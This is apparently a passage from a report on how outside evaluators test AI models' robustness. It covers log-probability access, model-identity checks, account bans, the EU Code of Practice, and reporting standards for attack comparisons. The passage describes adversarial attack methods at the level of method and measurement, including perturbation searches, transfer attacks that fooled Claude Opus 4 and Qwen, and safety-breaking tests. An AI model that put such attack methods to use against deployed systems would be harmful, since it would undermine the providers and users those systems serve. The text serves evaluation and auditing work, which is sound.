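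If a provider replaces the model partway through a perturbation search, the tester ends up comparing candidates scored by two different models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this among the practical obstacles for evaluators, along with providers that switch to compressed or weaker models without notice when they are overloaded. A tester without log-probabilities can still check whether the model changed by comparing it before and after an experiment. Based on the token counts Chauvin and colleagues report, one comparison costs about 33 cents with generated texts or 75 cents with algebra questions, but these methods are more likely to miss a small change than tests that use log-probabilities.

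Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should see the leak described in their paper as a feature. The columns of the final matrix identify a model almost uniquely, so an auditor who has measured them can check which model a service is running. If the outputs change but the columns do not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. This check requires full sets of probabilities, which have become much more expensive to collect since OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

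Account bans also limit evaluators. Chen and colleagues did not test RL-ATTACK on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro, because they expected providers' automated systems to suspend accounts after even a handful of adversarial prompts. As a result, their paper covers older and smaller models and leaves out the ones most people would want to know about. Their concern was about tests of safety behaviour, where the prompts break the providers' rules. Rewording film reviews does not break those rules, so tests of wrong labels may not carry the same risk.

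### Proposals for deeper access

If log-probabilities are too sensitive for the public, providers could give them to selected evaluators. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have access to the weights, even when the public will see only the model's answers, because auditors find more problems that way. They note that many attacks without gradients are inefficient versions of attacks that use them.

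They also explain how a provider could allow this without losing control of the weights. Auditors could run their tests through a special interface on the provider's own servers, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. They could also work at the provider's offices under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do on site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss the security of remote evaluations that examine more than a model's answers in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*.

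*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends answer-only access, describing it as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the results show how the system behaves in practice, with fewer risks than deeper access brings. For robustness tests, both positions have some merit. If a tester finds a wrong answer through the ordinary service, that is strong evidence of a weakness, even without log-probabilities or weights. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of robustness, and the additional access would help most in that case.

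The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that covers this kind of access. Companies that sign it must give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, which can include logits, gradients and activations, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if a comparable model has already proved safe or if they can't find suitable evaluators. Following the Code is voluntary because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request access to models itself.

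The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest gives evaluators the model's answers and little else. The middle level, which they equate with what the Code describes as the state of the art, adds log-probabilities or similar partial information. The highest includes the weights and gradients. They acknowledge that an evaluator with log-probabilities could work out the model's width, as Carlini and colleagues did, but think that technical controls and contracts can probably manage the risk.

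In practice, evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside organisations had under a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to anything beyond a model's answers as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Because the Code is about systemic risks, a researcher who wants to compare how well models withstand reworded exam questions would probably not qualify for access under it.

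### What a fair comparison has to report

Most comparisons of robustness will include some models that return log-probabilities and some that don't, and this can change the ranking. In the image tests by Zhang and colleagues, the search that combined transfer with comparison questions fooled the smallest Qwen model on 38 of the 57 images and Claude Opus 4 on 37, so the two look about equally robust. When the search used log-probabilities instead of the questions, it fooled Qwen on 55 images, but it couldn't be run on Claude, which doesn't return them. A paper that reported only the most successful attack on each model would compare 55 with 37 and make Claude look much more robust, which these tests can't establish.

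Using the same access doesn't make the test equally hard for every model either. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first image, so all 38 of those successes came from transfer. A comparison should therefore report results both under the access common to all models and under the strongest attack available on each.

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly. A robustness comparison should state for each model whether the service returned log-probabilities, for how many tokens, and whether reasoning was on. Results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and log-probabilities on should have a different label from results with reasoning on. The report should also give the date and exact model version, since a provider may later withdraw the model or its log-probabilities.

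The query budget should count every request sent to the model under test, including those used to rank words, repeat an answer, ask for a confidence rating, and train an attacker or a surrogate. Otherwise, an attack that needs 13 queries after thousands in training can look more efficient than one that needs 100 and no training. Reporting success at several budgets also helps, because a model that withstands 100 queries and fails at 1,000 is safer than one that fails immediately, but only if attackers face a query limit.

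The fairest measure of the strongest attack counts an input as broken if any of the attacks changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues do this for their two searches that used comparison questions, one starting from the original images and one from transferred images, which raises the share of broken inputs for Claude Opus 4 from 64.9% to 66.7%. The unaltered inputs then need the same number of tries, as with the distracting sentences added to maths problems, and the comparison should also report how often the model got them wrong.
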